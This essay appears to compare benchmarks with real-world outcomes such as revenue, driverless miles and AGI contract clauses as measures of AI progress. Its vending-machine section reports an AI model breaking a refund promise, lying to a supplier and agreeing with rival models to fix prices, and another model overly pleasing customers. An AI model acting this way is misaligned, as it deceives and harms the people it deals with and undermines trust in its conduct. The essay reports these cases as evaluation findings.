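# Driverless miles, revenue and other real-world outcomes as measures of AI progress

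## Why real-world outcomes are proposed in place of benchmarks

Researchers and companies measure AI progress mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators give to AI systems under controlled conditions, and a rule for scoring the results. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025), a plain-language guide, likens benchmarks to standardised tests and warns that a score may capture only one dimension of a job or an ability. People usually want to learn about a system's capability from the score, meaning what the system can do when someone gives it the task, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

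Outcome measures, the main alternative to benchmarks, track what AI systems do or earn in real use. Examples are the miles that cars drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel, the revenue of AI companies, the jobs that customers accept and pay for, and economic growth. The argument for these measures usually starts from four complaints about benchmarks: scores reach the maximum, test items leak or contain mistakes, few tests cover long use, and few cover how well a system fits an organisation's work.

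### What is wrong with benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. This can happen quickly. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, began as 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In July 2025 the best model scored 6.3%, as Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, a record at the time according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, which takes the figure from OpenAI's own tables.

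Part of that rise came from corrections to the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the FrontierMath problem set after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, and Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, notes that scores rose across the board on the corrected set. The corrections can't explain most of the 91-percentage-point rise, but they make the first and last scores less comparable than they look.

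Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a small model of why fixed tests wear out. They write a system's score as

score = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the system's true quality, ξ is any systematic distortion, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the benchmark. As B falls, noise takes up more of the score. B is itself a sum over the test items, and each item contributes

ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

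Here ω is the item's weight, θ is its difficulty, c is the capability of the best systems, and z, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the item has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it. The function φ has a single peak at zero, so an item separates systems best when its difficulty matches c, and it contributes almost nothing once every leading system can solve it. As c rises, the useful part of the test shrinks to a few very hard items. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing new ones rises ever more steeply, because few people can write them.

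That assumption is plausible. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* also reports that replacements for the old text-only tests take more time and money. Still, researchers keep making harder tests. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026 and gave each AI system a budget of $300 per problem. Scores on Tier 4 had no room left to rise, but GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on these problems.

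Leaked and faulty items can also spoil a score long before it nears the maximum. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The system is given the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if hidden tests accept it. OpenAI published the set in 2024 and reported an audit of it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. One test required a function named get_annotation, so a good fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the problem description.

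The auditors picked problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% figure is not an estimate for the whole set. But the roughly 82 faulty problems they found make up about 16% of the 500, and a system that solved everything else would score around 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, and much of the remaining gap to 100% was due to bad test design.

In the same audit, OpenAI checked whether models had seen the benchmark's tasks in training by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number. This could have happened without cheating, because the bug reports come from public code that many AI developers use as training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label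 "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then audited it too. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Even on the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 27.4% were broken, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks. Some tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Because faults can raise a score as well as lower it, a reader can't correct for them by adding a few points.

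Most benchmark tasks are also too short to show how unreliable a system is over longer work. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time, if the errors are independent and it can't repair them. In *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) reviewed 84 papers on the evaluation of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. Of these papers, 83% included technical measures such as accuracy, 30% included economic measures, and 5% included any measurement over time.

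Their review stops in April 2025, and test designers have since moved towards longer tasks. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast transcript, the engineer Tom Adamczewski describes MirrorCode, a test in which an AI system must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. He guesses that the hardest program AI could definitely rebuild would take an unaided engineer several weeks, though he calls this extremely speculative. The complaint is therefore weaker for work with an exact specification, but it still applies to messier work, where nobody can write down in advance what a correct result looks like.

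The last complaint is that benchmarks don't fit the needs of the organizations that use AI. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) write that an employer might ask whether a new tool saves staff time or creates rework, and whether it shifts liability onto frontline workers. Accuracy scores don't measure either of these. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues collect cases reported by others, including a drive-through ordering system that McDonald's developed with IBM and shut down after errors such as an order with 260 Chicken McNuggets. They give no test score for the system to compare with its failure, so the case illustrates the complaint more than it proves it.

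A cleaner version of the point comes from theory. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, imagine an economy with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. Coordinators have 1 at both but are very good at helping other people work together. The competence L of a person or a team is the harmonic mean of its average skills:

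L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

Under this formula, the weaker skill limits overall competence. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8, and a coordinator has 1. In a team with equal numbers of coders and writers, both skills average 5, so the team's competence is also 5. An AI with a skill of 3 at each task would outscore all fourteen people individually but fall well short of the mixed team. Without the coordinators, the twelve specialists form two firms and produce 165.3 units. Adding one coordinator to each firm raises output by 10%, to 182.0, even though the two coordinators scored lowest on the test. The numbers are invented, and Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts, but the example shows that individual scores can rank workers in the wrong order for an employer.

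### From capability to economic value

An AI system's capabilities produce economic value only after several steps. Someone has to turn the capability into a product, with an interface, a price and often a permit. People and firms then have to adopt the product. Economists call the spread of an existing technology to more users and uses "diffusion". Economic value comes last, when users produce more, spend less or get something they could not have had before. Benchmarks measure capability at the start of this process, whereas revenue is measured near the end.

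Adoption of AI can lag far behind its capabilities. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, writes in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

Benchmark scores and real-world outcomes can diverge widely. In an invented example, a company sells an AI system that drafts replies to insurance claims and runs it on the same fixed test each year.

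| | Correct drafts in the test | Client firms | Drafts per firm | Price per draft | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60% | 100 | 1,000 | $1.00 | $100,000 |
| Year 2 | 60% | 400 | 1,000 | $1.00 | $400,000 |
| Year 3 | 90% | 400 | 1,000 | $0.25 | $100,000 |

In year 2 the company builds its tool into software that claims offices already use, and revenue quadruples even though the model is the same. In year 3 a much better model arrives, but so does a competitor. The price falls by three quarters, and revenue returns to its original level. Anyone who judged the model's capability by revenue would have been wrong both times. In year 3 the clients also get better drafts for a quarter of the price, a gain that doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

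Economic outcomes also don't have to change smoothly as AI capabilities improve. In one simulation, Imas and colleagues raise only the AI's ability to coordinate and hold its coding and writing skills fixed, so a benchmark of those skills would show no change throughout. Employment stays the same at first. Then, near a coordination level of 0.85, firms made up only of AI become cheaper than firms of humans, and the number of employed specialists falls from twelve to zero.

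### The case for outcome measures, and the reply

Revenue and miles driven are hard to saturate because they have no maximum, unlike the score on a 43-problem test. Some real-world measures do have one, such as the percentage of firms that use AI, which can't exceed 100. Revenue and miles are also units that people understand. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks with a rule for adding up the results, and points out that a graph of progress measured this way changes shape depending on how much weight each task gets.

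Real-world outcomes also change who judges the system. A client who renews a contract has assessed the system over months of real work, by standards that no test designer had to guess. This addresses the complaints about long use and fit. There are also no answers to leak, because next week's traffic and customers haven't arrived yet.

These advantages are real, but each is limited. Clients also pay for things they only hope will work, and investors can fund prices below cost for years. Although a driverless-car company can't memorise next week's traffic, it can choose which streets its cars drive on.

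Disappointment with benchmarks adds to the appeal of real-world outcomes. One example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that resist web search. In the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve such questions, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than those that had appeared by the time models scored about 50%. He suspects that long, complicated work may be inherently hard to capture in a test. Burnham disagrees, at least in part. He argues that a high GPQA score showed that a system could answer self-contained science questions, and that people who took it to mean the system could do science inferred more than the score showed. He also thinks the scores gave an accurate overall picture, given how much money has since gone into AI.

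Burnham makes the stronger argument about what GPQA measured. But Adamczewski's point still holds, because people who make decisions about AI do want to infer real-world performance from benchmark scores, and they can't tell from the scores alone how much they can infer.

The stronger part of the defence of benchmarks is that evaluators can choose when to test and what to test. They can run a benchmark on the day a model is released or earlier, as Epoch did with GPT-5.4, while sales figures take months. Benchmarks can also cover abilities that no one sells. Burnham's August 2026 piece sets out nine questions that he wants tests to help answer, and several concern things that no company's accounts measure, such as whether AI can carry out AI research, whether more thinking time lets a system solve almost anything, and whether a system can learn on the fly. To test learning on the fly, Epoch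 has systems play a long, campaign-style board game repeatedly, and so far they have shown little or no improvement with practice. If that changed, the test would show it well before revenue figures could. For dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, a measure that changes only after widespread use comes too late to be much help.

Control matters because it separates the model's effect on results from the effects of everything around it. In the insurance example, only the fixed-test column showed that year 2's success came from distribution.

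Benchmarks also allow comparison between models, but only if the test conditions match, and often they don't. OpenAI quotes 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, while noze cites a score of 63% from the organisation that runs the test. OpenAI's score is higher because the software around the model included features that OpenAI had designed. Burnham himself warns of "benchmaxxing", where developers chase high scores while their models lag in the abilities that the tests are supposed to measure.

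One way to address the weakness of single tests is to combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this to give each AI system one number. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes the underlying idea as stitching benchmarks together. A statistical model uses all the available scores to estimate a capability for each system and a difficulty for each benchmark. Two systems that never took the same test can then be placed on one scale, and when a test saturates, harder ones extend the scale upwards.

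The method works because scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, even across subjects that seem unrelated. The reason is unsettled. Models may have a general factor of ability, something like IQ in humans, or developers may work on every subject before each release, for instance by buying training data for each. In the second case, the index would partly measure how hard companies prepare for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Either way, an ECI point has no natural meaning outside the index. Burnham hopes that someone will one day be able to translate a point into revenue, which implies that nobody can yet.

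Imas and colleagues are roughly right about where benchmarks are useful. They accept that benchmarks may be good measures of what models can do, but call them potentially misleading signals of economic transformation. They want more measurement of both capabilities and economic change, through tests of how output grows as more copies of the same AI work together and data on what firms spend on AI relative to their human payroll.

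### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

A construct is what a measurement is meant to capture, such as coding ability or productivity. Construct validity is the degree to which the number measures it, and this depends on the claim the number is used to support. A company's revenue, for example, is good evidence that customers want its product but poor evidence that the product improved this year. Holmes and colleagues observe that some benchmark developers never state their construct and treat the score as self-explanatory. It is easy to make the same mistake with outcome measures, perhaps even easier, because dollars and miles seem concrete.

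A measure can also lose its validity once people are rewarded for raising it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

- Regressional: whoever selects the highest score also selects luck. Of fifty equally good models, the one at the top of the table will probably do worse on a fresh set of questions.
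- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down far outside it. Among human programmers more code may go with more finished features, but that says little about a system that writes a million lines a day.
- Causal: the measure and the goal move together without the measure causing the goal, so a push on the measure leaves the goal where it was. Good products attract many users, yet giving a product away attracts users without making it any better.
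- Adversarial: people with aims of their own learn the rule and exploit it. A start-up that needs sales before a funding round finds a partner who will buy from it if it buys the same amount back.

The leak of SWE-bench Verified problems into training data didn't require bad intent, because developers already train on public code. Outcome measures are mostly safe from accidental leaks, but people can make far more money by raising them, so the causal and adversarial forms of Goodhart's law deserve the closest attention.

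### Five questions for any outcome measure

1. What is the unit? Two miles can be very different amounts of driving, one on an empty road at dawn and the other past a school at closing time. The same goes for a "user" who opened an app once in a month and one who works in it all day.

2. What is it divided by? A total grows when a company buys more cars or signs up more customers. To learn whether the system got better, a reader usually needs a rate, such as crashes per million miles or accepted jobs per hundred attempts.

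3. Who sets the counting rule? Accounting standards govern the revenue that a company books for a past year. A revenue run rate, which multiplies a recent short period up to a full year, leaves the company to choose the period.

4. Who reports it? A company that publishes its own figure can choose the moment, and can stop when the figure turns. A regulator that requires the number every year removes that choice, even if the company still does the counting.

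5. Who gains if it rises? The answer may be a firm that wants investors, a manager with a target or an agency that wants its policy to look good. If the same party also sets the rule and reports the result, a reader should look for an outside count before relying on the number.

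## Tests of AI defined by money earned or jobs done

A few proposals define a milestone in AI progress by a real-world outcome. Depending on the proposal, AI reaches the milestone once it can do people's jobs, multiply a sum of money or speed up the world economy. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people across most kinds of work. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly included a test of this kind, with a great deal of money depending on it.

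### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Nilsson's test, which the Foresight Institute quotes, requires AI programs that can perform the jobs humans ordinarily perform. It measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a set of lecture slides (Nilsson, 2008), samples 22 jobs from a list of more than 1,500, including computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and he replied that human-level AI should be able to do them because humans do.

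The fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably is a more useful measure than the pass mark because it can rise gradually, but it needs a weighting rule. If every job title counts equally, automating geographers adds as much as automating retail salespeople, who are far more numerous. Weighting by wages or number of workers would give the same machines a different score. The test also needs someone to decide what "acceptably" means in each job. Employers are the natural judges, but they only know about jobs in which they have tried a machine.

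Nilsson later changed the test to require only the capability to automate a job, whether or not anyone has done so. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the passage. One of his reasons was that many current jobs will probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. Under this version, slow adoption no longer lowers the result, but the test measures capability instead of an outcome and needs another method of checking. MIRI suggests a fixed list of important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. Those exams would be benchmarks, and passing one wouldn't show that a machine could do the job for a year.

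A collection of narrow systems could also pass, because Nilsson wrote of programs in the plural. His wording would be satisfied by 1,500 specialised programs, each built at great expense for one job. MIRI favours the employment test, but its own examples show that a narrow system can do a hard task without general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors thought that a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect. Machines later beat the best players, but MIRI still saw AGI as decades away in 2013. Google's self-driving car relied on precise maps the company had made in advance, a "cheat" that MIRI's essayist doubts he would have thought of in the 1960s. To rule out such shortcuts, an evaluator would have to give a single system jobs that its developers hadn't prepared it for, and record how long it took to learn them.

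### Suleyman's million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. As Fortune (2023) describes it, an AI gets $100,000 in seed money and has to turn it into $1 million by devising an original product, writing an e-commerce plan, finding manufacturers and listing the product for sale. Suleyman wanted to measure whether a system can set goals, plan and carry out complex tasks, an ability he called "artificial capable intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*, he predicted that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years, or by around mid-2025.

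Fortune's version of the test requires a profit of $900,000, and The Decoder's requires $1 million. The deadline matters more than this difference. Neither account includes one, but Suleyman's 2023 essay on the test in *MIT Technology Review* allows only "a few months". Hackaday (2023) objected that a spreadsheet script that studied mutual funds could do as well if the investment had long enough to mature. At a return of 7% a year, $100,000 becomes $1 million in about 34 years. Suleyman's deadline and his demand for an original product both rule this out.

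Luck is harder to exclude. A single all-or-nothing bet at fair odds turns $100,000 into $1 million one time in ten. If ten developers each let a system place such a bet independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

and the public would probably hear only about the winner. Selling a product is less random than this, but a hit still owes something to luck, so a convincing test would need many runs at $100,000 each. Hackaday also points out that most people would fail. A failed run is therefore poor evidence that an AI is less able than a typical person.

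An accountant could easily check the final balance, but it would be much harder to establish how much people had helped. Someone has to open a bank account and sign contracts, and a human who quietly rejects the AI's worst product ideas could be responsible for most of the profit. An evaluator would need a full log of the decisions, including every human intervention.

### Nadella's 10% growth

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed a much harder test in *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the real benchmark is "the world growing at 10%" and dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". When Patel asked what Microsoft would do if its AI revenue grew tenfold, Nadella replied that economic growth has to come first. He argued that if AI is like the Industrial Revolution, it should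 produce similar growth, and the industries that use AI should benefit most, not the technology companies.

Nadella's threshold is less definite than that phrase suggests. Moments earlier he had mentioned 10%, 7% and a developed world growing at 5% after inflation. An economy doubles in about 14 years at 5% growth, but in about 7 at 10%. He also didn't specify how long the growth would have to last. Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion and calculated that 10% growth would mean an extra $10 trillion a year.

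National statistical offices could check the result, and no AI company controls their figures. But the figures wouldn't show what caused the growth. A rebound from a deep recession can lift growth for a year without AI. AI could also become able to do most office work long before firms reorganise around it. Nadella told Patel that deployment would be "a real challenge" because organisations have to change how they work. Several years of 10% growth in the world economy would be hard to explain without some enormous technological change. The absence of such growth is much weaker evidence, because it could mean either that AI isn't capable or that firms haven't adopted it.

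Nadella also had an interest in how AGI was defined, because Microsoft at the time stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft would have benefited from a demanding standard, especially one that OpenAI couldn't simply declare it had met. That doesn't make the standard wrong, but it is a reason not to treat it as a neutral proposal.

### The profit threshold in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

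Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI planned to cover its computing costs by licensing what it called "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*).

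This is close to Nilsson's employment test, except that it refers to "most" work rather than all of it, and it leaves the same questions open. The wording doesn't make clear whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages. OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived, according to Fortune (2025), and that decision would free it from its own obligations.

A later agreement, made in 2023 but not disclosed, apparently added a profit requirement. Willison quotes a December 2024 report on it by The Information, a technology news site. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this requirement as an addition to the older definition, so a system would also have to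 outperform humans at most valuable work.

The $100 billion threshold came from the limit on what investors could collect, not from an estimate of what AGI would earn. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, when it had invested about $13 billion, set a target close to that limit. The threshold makes sense as a payment term, most likely meant to protect the investors' return by keeping OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before OpenAI's technology had earned enough to pay them.

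The profit condition is an odd definition of AGI. Search engines and smartphones have earned their makers far more than $100 billion without general intelligence. A system that outperformed people at nearly every job would fail the condition if competition forced OpenAI to sell it at cost. One advantage of the condition over the 2019 wording was that auditors can measure profits.

Microsoft and OpenAI could still have disagreed about whether the test had been met, because profit depends on what a company chooses to spend as well as on what its systems can do. Suppose an AI company takes in $60 billion a year. It spends $30 billion on serving customers and $40 billion on research and new models, so it loses $10 billion. If it halves its spending on research and new models, it makes a profit of $10 billion with the same systems. When The Decoder wrote about the clause, OpenAI was losing money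 and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Past accounts couldn't have settled whether its systems had the *ability* to generate $100 billion. Microsoft could have pointed to the losses, and OpenAI could have answered that its systems had that ability and that it was investing for growth.

*OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a press article on the renegotiation, argues that OpenAI had an obvious incentive to announce AGI as soon as possible, to regain control of its intellectual property, and that Microsoft had an equally obvious incentive to delay this. More was at stake than the embarrassment an ordinary benchmark result might cause, because a ruling on this clause would have transferred valuable rights from one company to the other.

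The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. Under the new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided. Other terms still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.
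- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service Azure would stay the exclusive host of OpenAI's programming interface, until AGI.

A panel prevents one party from judging its own case, but it needs a standard to apply. OpenAI's announcement names no panel members and gives no criteria. In a joint statement from February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed, but they didn't restate the definition.

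Two months later, in April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence for models and products still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The two companies with the most practical experience of an AGI threshold thus chose fixed dates and a cap instead. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, "as far as I can tell", and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, agrees. They are probably right about the commercial terms. But the April announcement doesn't mention the panel or the separate rights to research methods, so a declaration of AGI might still have an effect there.

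### Vending machines as a small-scale test

Researchers have tried something like Suleyman's test at much lower stakes. In February 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It emails suppliers, orders stock and sets prices, while software simulates the suppliers' replies and the customers' purchases. The score is the model's net worth at the end, including unsold stock, but because all the trade is simulated, it doesn't measure real earnings.

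Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, averaged about $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with, and every model Backlund and Petersson tested had runs that went wrong. In one of them, Claude decided the business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A business owner would care about the runs that went wrong at least as much as the average.

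In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. According to Anthropic's report from that June, Claude didn't take up a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sold online for $15. It also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. Many of these losses came from its readiness to please people who enjoyed haggling with it. In a second phase, which Anthropic reported on in December 2025, weeks with a loss largely disappeared. By then the shop had newer Claude models, better software and a procedure for checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Because all of these changed, the improvement in profit doesn't measure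 how much better the models had become.

Vending-Bench 2, from November 2025, simulates a full year, with suppliers who may overcharge or deliver late. Models again start with $500, and the score is the final bank balance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,478 at launch, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,018 in February 2026. Both multiplied their money more than tenfold, the ratio Suleyman asked for. They wouldn't necessarily pass his test, though, because they had a simulated year instead of a few months, and one vending machine has too few customers to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, far more than either model made.

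Some of Opus 4.6's profit came from conduct that a real business could be sued for, and the score counted it like any other profit. Andon Labs had instructed the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. To get a lower price, it falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else. In a version where several models ran competing machines, it proposed to its rivals that they all charge the same prices, and they agreed. Andon Labs found signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real shop.

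Claude Sonnet 3.7's shop lost money partly because the model was too generous, while Opus 4.6's made money partly because the model was willing to deceive. Profit therefore depends on how generous and honest a model is as well as on its business skill, and the final balance doesn't separate these. To measure business skill, an evaluator has to decide beforehand which kinds of profit don't count, and read the emails as well as the balance.

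## Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs self-driving taxis and regularly announces how far they have driven. A driverless mile is a mile on public roads with no human at the wheel. This measure is easier to interpret than a vending machine's profit, which an AI can increase by lying to suppliers. But Waymo's early totals counted a different kind of mile, and the current total leaves out much of the information needed to judge the technology.

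### From test drivers to empty driver's seats

While Waymo was still a project inside Google, the team announced more than 2 million "fully-autonomous" miles in Waymo's *Two million miles closer to a fully autonomous future* (2016). The first million had taken six years and the second 16 months. Test drivers rode in the cars and reported on how the cars braked and turned. Waymo's *A record month in miles* (2016) defines the miles in such counts as those driven "autonomously", with the car fully in control. In August 2016 the fleet of 58 cars drove 170,000 miles, 126,000 of them autonomously.

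Waymo counted a mile if its software was driving, even with a trained person ready to correct it. Miles driven with such a person would now be called supervised miles, and they make up nearly all of Tesla's much larger total. Waymo's count reached 20 million in January 2020, and most of those miles were still driven with a test driver aboard.

In July 2025 Waymo (2025) announced 100 million "fully autonomous" miles. The term was the same as in 2016, but the count now covered only what Waymo calls "rider-only" miles, driven with nobody at the wheel. EVMagz reported 96 million rider-only miles to the end of June 2025, so the 100 million cannot include the 20 million older miles. A graph that joins the totals for 2016, 2020 and 2025 would mix two quantities and understate the progress, since a mile without a test driver is harder to achieve.

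The rider-only total reached 127 million miles by the end of September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025) and 170.7 million by December (Chowdhry, *Waymo*, 2026). The company announced 200 million in February 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone*). Waymo's safety page gives 271.3 million to the end of June 2026, from five metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

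A running total never falls, so a slowdown shows only in the miles added each quarter. Waymo added about 31 million miles in the third quarter of 2025 and about 44 million in the fourth. It added roughly 50 million in each of the next two quarters, though part of the first 50 million came from Waymo (2026) including Atlanta for the first time. In late October, El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) still gave the June figure as the latest. If that pace held, the total passed 300 million around the end of August.

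Most of the growth in Waymo's mileage since 2016 comes from adding cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a fleet of about 4,000. At 50 million miles a quarter, each car drives roughly 4,200 miles a month, compared with about 2,200 autonomous miles in August 2016. The fleet grew about 70-fold, while the distance per car roughly doubled. The mileage total doesn't show Waymo's biggest technical step in those ten years, which was removing the test driver from the car.

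### What a number of miles can prove

Waymo also uses its mileage as evidence about how to build AI. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that the miles have settled an old dispute over whether cameras alone are enough for a self-driving car. Waymo combines cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The miles are good evidence that this combination works on the streets where Waymo operates, but without a comparable camera-only fleet, they can't show that cameras alone would fail.

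Mileage is better suited to questions about safety. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a driverless fleet would need to drive to show that its rate of crashes, injuries or deaths is no higher than that of human drivers.

The simplest case is a fleet with no failures at all. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, if F stays the same and the miles are independent. Suppose that chance is only 5%. A fleet with a failure rate of F or higher would then very rarely have a clean record over n miles, so an analyst who sees a clean record can rule out such rates with 95% confidence. For any confidence level C, the required distance satisfies

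(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F

In 2013, Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05), or about 3.00, divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile). Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would have needed 12.5 years to cover that distance, whereas Waymo now covers it in about 16 months.

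Waymo's total must have passed 275 million driverless miles in July 2026. That doesn't show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

The formula only works for a record without deaths, and people have died in crashes that involved a Waymo car. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The human rate includes every death, whoever was to blame, so anyone who leaves out crashes that Waymo didn't cause needs a human rate with the same omission. Kalra and Paddock also give a version for fleets with some failures, which requires about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. Even a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have only a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

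The human rate of 1.09 also covers a wider range of driving than Waymo's, including freeways, country roads, and vehicles from lorries to motorcycles. Motorcycle riders die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, a limit that analysts raised in Quartz (2026). If human drivers of ordinary cars on those roads had half the national death rate, the required distance would double to 550 million miles.

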